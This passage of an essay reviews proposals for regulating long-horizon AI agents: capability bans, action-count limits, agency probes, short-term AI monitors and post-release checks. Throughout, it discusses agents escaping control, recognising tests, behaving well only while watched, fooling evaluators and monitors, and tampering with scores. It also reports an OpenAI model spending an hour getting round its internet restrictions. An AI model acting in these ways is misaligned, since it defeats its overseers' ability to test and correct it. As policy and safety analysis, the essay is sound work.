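Cohen would have the law define long-term planning agents and prohibit developers from building any above a certain level of capability. Regulators would list the capabilities that could let an agent escape control and estimate the resources needed to produce them. One rough measure of those resources is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Cohen did not give a firm threshold. He would exempt systems that only imitate people, because he expects even a very good imitation to act much as a person would.

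Such a ban would stop some useful and harmless systems. Cohen accepts this and thinks better research could reduce the number of harmless systems banned, but he doesn't think governments can wait for it. Other countries might build what one country prohibits, so he suggests treaties with verification or limits on access to hardware. If a ban is politically impossible for now, he would start with smaller measures, such as making companies disclose more about their safety tests.

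A regulator would also have trouble identifying a system's planning horizon. It could inspect the training records to see how long each run lasted, when the system received rewards and whether the developer used a discount factor. But a model trained on short tasks could still make long-term plans when a user asks. The definition covers algorithms *designed* to prefer plans that work over a long period, so a developer could argue that its model was designed only to follow instructions.

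### Limiting the number of actions without a human turn

A run-length limit avoids this problem because an outsider can count actions without knowing the agent's goals. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, Osogami (2025) argues that developers can usually exclude actions that are dangerous in isolation, such as launching a nuclear weapon. A short sequence of the remaining actions is probably safe. But thousands or millions of actions chosen to work together could cause a catastrophe, even if each one looks harmless.

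Under his basic rule, an agent may take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. After T actions, it must stop or consult a person. Developers would tell a regulator which actions the agent can take alone and the maximum number it can take before a person intervenes, and would submit evidence that shorter sequences are safe. Limits would vary by type of agent, so one that controls physical equipment might get a lower limit than one that writes text.

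Osogami prefers this to assessing the state of the world after each action. An agent working on the open internet sees only a small part of the world, and nobody can list every state that might lead to a global catastrophe.

He also thinks that training compute is an incomplete measure of risk. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common estimate of training compute is

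C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training data. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 4 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. But a model can also become more capable by doing more calculations when it answers, for example by searching through many possible plans. Those calculations don't count as training.

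Counting the calculations an agent uses to answer also has problems. Several copies of an agent can work in parallel, and an agent can save results from one run and use them in another. An agent that continues to learn can learn to answer quickly where it once needed a long search. Osogami would keep training compute as one measure among several.

The EU AI Act's presumption doesn't depend on how far ahead a model plans or how long it runs, although the Act also allows a model to be classified on other grounds. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model responds to signs of a violation, not to a fixed run length.

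### What a run-length limit would miss

Evidence about how an agent behaves over T − 1 actions may not apply to T actions. Osogami warns that an agent could recognise a test or behave well until a particular date. It could also behave well until it had taken more actions than any test allowed. His rule therefore doesn't solve Cohen's testing problem, though it limits how much an agent can do before a person checks it again.

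The required evidence could also take a long time to collect. By the rule of three, showing that a sequence causes serious harm less than once in a million runs takes about three million harmless runs. If a regulator raised the limit by one action a week, going from 10 actions to 1,000 would take 19 years. Doubling the limit each time would reach 1,000 in seven rounds, but each round would depend on the less certain assumption that sequences twice as long are nearly as safe. Osogami intends his approach to slow the growth of autonomy, but he doesn't specify how much evidence would be enough.

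The limit also depends on what counts as an action. Osogami suggests counting actions that affect the outside world, such as a request to another program, and ignoring each word an agent generates while thinking. But a developer could still combine fifty commands in one script and count the script as one action. With several agents, Osogami would count all their connected actions together. He has no solution for agents that happen to help each other without a common controller.

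A human turn may add little protection if the person just clicks "continue". An agent that retains its goal can resume the same plan after every approval, so resetting the count doesn't shorten its planning horizon. The person needs a record of what the agent has done and enough time to review it. OpenAI's model took an hour to find a way around its internet restrictions, so a one-day limit would not have prevented that incident.

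### Limiting agency itself

In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose regulating agency, the property that makes an agent hard to control. They treat agency as separate from intelligence and divide it into three parts. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks. Independent operation is how far it can proceed without asking a person. Goal persistence is how strongly it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles.

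They would measure these properties from a model's internal activity, using simple statistical models called probes. A second set of probes would change that activity while the model runs:

h_new = h + αv

where h is the activity in one layer of the model, v is the direction associated with, say, goal persistence, and α is the size of the change. A controller would adjust α until the measured persistence reached a chosen level. In earlier work, researchers used similar probes to control a chatbot's assumptions about its user's age, gender, education and income. Boddy and Joseph suggest that the method could work for agency, but they haven't tested it.

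If it did work, regulators could require tests before release, set different limits for different industries and prohibit agency above a fixed level. Insurers could charge more for agents with high agency in sensitive work. An agent in critical infrastructure might have low independence but high persistence, to keep a service running reliably. A research assistant might have more independence but fewer fixed preferences.

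These properties all differ from planning horizon. An agent can persist for hours on a task due today or drop a thirty-year plan at the first obstacle. Independent operation is closer to run length, but it describes what an agent can do rather than how long someone lets it work.

Reducing goal persistence could have prevented OpenAI's model from spending an hour trying to get around its internet restrictions. It could also have made the model worse at recovering from ordinary errors, which most successful coding agents in Zhao, Li and colleagues' study had to do. The probes would need to distinguish trying again after a software error from trying again after a refusal. A regulator should see evidence that they can do this before using them to set a legal limit.

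### Using short-term AI to check long-term AI

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over by playing “3-dimensional chess”*, an essay from November 2022, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman doubt that long-term planners would have a decisive advantage. They think it's a mistake to compare a future AI with people working alone, because people will have powerful AI systems with short-term goals, such as writing a program or designing a bridge. In their view, humans would lose control only if powerful AIs had long-term goals and were also much more useful than AIs with short-term goals in several important fields.

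One proposal defines a short-term task partly by whether someone can judge the work on its own merits. Designing a bridge counts as short-term, even though the bridge has to stand for decades, because engineers can test the design before building it. Devising a company's ten-year strategy does not, because nobody can assess the strategy confidently until the company has tried it.

One of their reasons is that greater intelligence may help less at longer horizons. Sophisticated weather models beat simple ones over a few days, but the advantage disappears further ahead because small uncertainties grow. They expect company strategy and politics to work similarly. They imagine two firms, one run entirely by AI and one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and doubt the first would have much advantage.

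Tetlock and colleagues' forecasts about borders fit this view, since they barely beat the base rate at 25 years. Barak and Edelman's data on Swedish men are less convincing. In those data, chief executives of large companies scored 0.85 standard deviations above average on an army test of cognitive ability, compared with 1.2 for doctors. But companies choose executives for many reasons besides cognitive ability, and differences between people may not show what a far more capable AI could do.

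A long-term planner also doesn't need to predict the next ten years in detail, because money, computing power, access to other systems and avoiding shutdown would be useful in almost any future. Unpredictability could make these advantages more valuable, since they would help the agent deal with whatever happened.

The difficulty of training is another reason for their doubt. If an agent is rewarded only at the end and has a 1% chance of reaching a dead end at each step, only about one run in 23,000 gets through 1,000 steps, which leaves the agent few successes to learn from. This problem has become less serious since 2022, as developers have trained agents on longer tasks, but much of the progress has been on work that a program can check. That fits Barak and Edelman's prediction that AI would be most useful where people can evaluate the results quickly.

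They suggest using short-term AIs to find security flaws, write software with mathematical proofs of its safety and monitor other AIs. These defences would also protect against human criminals. Cohen is sceptical about using reinforcement learning agents as monitors, because a stronger agent that gained control could offer them more reward than people can. A short planning horizon wouldn't prevent this if the monitor received the reward immediately.

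Cohen's objection applies to some defences more than others. A simple program can check a mathematical proof regardless of which AI wrote it or why. Cohen also has more confidence in monitors that only imitate people, which he compares to an organisation of humans. Developers could therefore rely more on proofs and less on one AI's willingness to report another. But a proof covers only the properties that someone specified, and it won't stop an agent from persuading an employee to hand over a password.

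In the first reply posted under Barak and Edelman's essay, the commenter agrees that deliberately focusing on narrow, short-term systems could significantly delay the danger, "though not indefinitely". A delay would still be valuable if researchers used it to find better ways to test long-term planners.

### Whether training on short tasks produces short-term aims

AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued in a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that current training should mostly produce short-term aims, because developers don't run reinforcement learning over year-long tasks. He said the runs last "a week or a month at most", though Wiblin's summary of the interview gives a limit of a week for now. Shah therefore expects a model to learn to get a high score by the end of the run, by cheating if necessary, rather than to pursue power over many years. He still thinks long-term power-seeking,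 the more dangerous result, is plausible enough to justify a lot of work to prevent it.

A week can be a long time for a fast agent. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes about 60,000 steps in a week, far more than the 1,000 at which taking control became worthwhile in the earlier example. But if taking control took months of preparation, an objective that ended after a week would give the agent no reason to start. Shah's argument is therefore more reassuring about slow, elaborate plans than about quick ways to tamper with a score.

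OpenAI said in July that its long-running models may act for days or even weeks. This doesn't contradict Shah, because it describes how long the models run in use, not in training. Neither length shows how far ahead a model's aims extend. Barak and Edelman make a related point about a programmer AI that writes the tests for its own future work. It could write a faulty test, accepting a low score now to get high scores later, but it has no incentive to do so if training rewards each task separately. They acknowledge that long-term goals might still emerge by accident.

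Safety researchers disagree about how a model trained on short tasks will behave when it gets a much longer one. One view is that the long task is usually a different kind of task. Reducing reported crime within ten minutes has little in common with reducing it over ten years, so training on the first wouldn't give a model a specific strategy for the second. The model would be more likely to rely on a general habit it learned across many tasks, such as following instructions.

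The opposing view is that the general habit could instead be to do whatever the evaluator will rate highly. The two habits produce almost the same behaviour during short tasks, but they produce different behaviour when the model can fool the evaluator. Developers will also want models that succeed at longer work and will look for training methods that produce them. Going from one second to one month multiplies the length by about 2.6 million, while going from one month to two years multiplies it by only 24. A method that works across the first range may extend to the second without much difficulty. But if two-year work requires different skills or offers new opportunities to deceive people, the small multiple is misleading.

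### Whether later checks would reveal the failure

This disagreement matters less if developers can catch the problem after release. Training needs feedback on a huge number of answers, so each judgement has to be cheap. Developers decide whether to keep using a model much less often, so they can spend thousands of times as much on each decision. They can bring in specialists and follow the results for a year.

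A model that learned to please its training evaluators might fail such a check, because it was never trained to pass it. But a developer who tries many versions and keeps the one that passes is also selecting for models that can fool the check. If each of twenty faulty versions has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. A developer can't repeat a one-year check many times, but can run it on many versions at once. Developers could also train a model to predict the check's result and use the predictions as training rewards, which would make the check less independent of training.

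A one-year check may also be too short. A year of results can show that an adviser's clients stopped saving, but not that they will run out of money at 80. An agent that behaves well for a year because it expects people to be watching could also pass. Even measures that developers keep out of training can't show that an agent will remain safe indefinitely.

### Safety tests may hold only up to a certain task length

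If an AI can write only a paragraph, its developers can't observe how well it would develop a character over a whole novel, even if they think they have taught it good judgement about characters. Similarly, safety training may not show how a model would behave on long tasks. A model that refuses dangerous requests and answers politely has demonstrated good behaviour on tasks of a few minutes. Managing a research project for a month could involve conflicts between goals, control over money and opportunities to hide mistakes that never arise in a short conversation.

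Task length here means the time a skilled person would need to do the task, as in METR's time horizon. An agent might finish a month of human work in two days, so letting a weak agent run for a month wouldn't be equivalent to testing an agent on a month-long task. Evaluators could report the longest tasks they had tested a safety method on, and the kind of work involved, and treat the method's effect on longer tasks as unknown. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model supports this practice.

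Developers could try month-long tasks first in fields where an agent has less opportunity to gain power. In medical research, for example, an agent could plan experiments and divide a budget while people checked its spending and its treatment of patients. This would give better evidence about long-term conduct than any number of short conversations, although the agent might behave well only because it knew it was being watched. But AI companies have a strong incentive to start by automating their own research, and a misaligned agent doing that work could influence the design of its successors.
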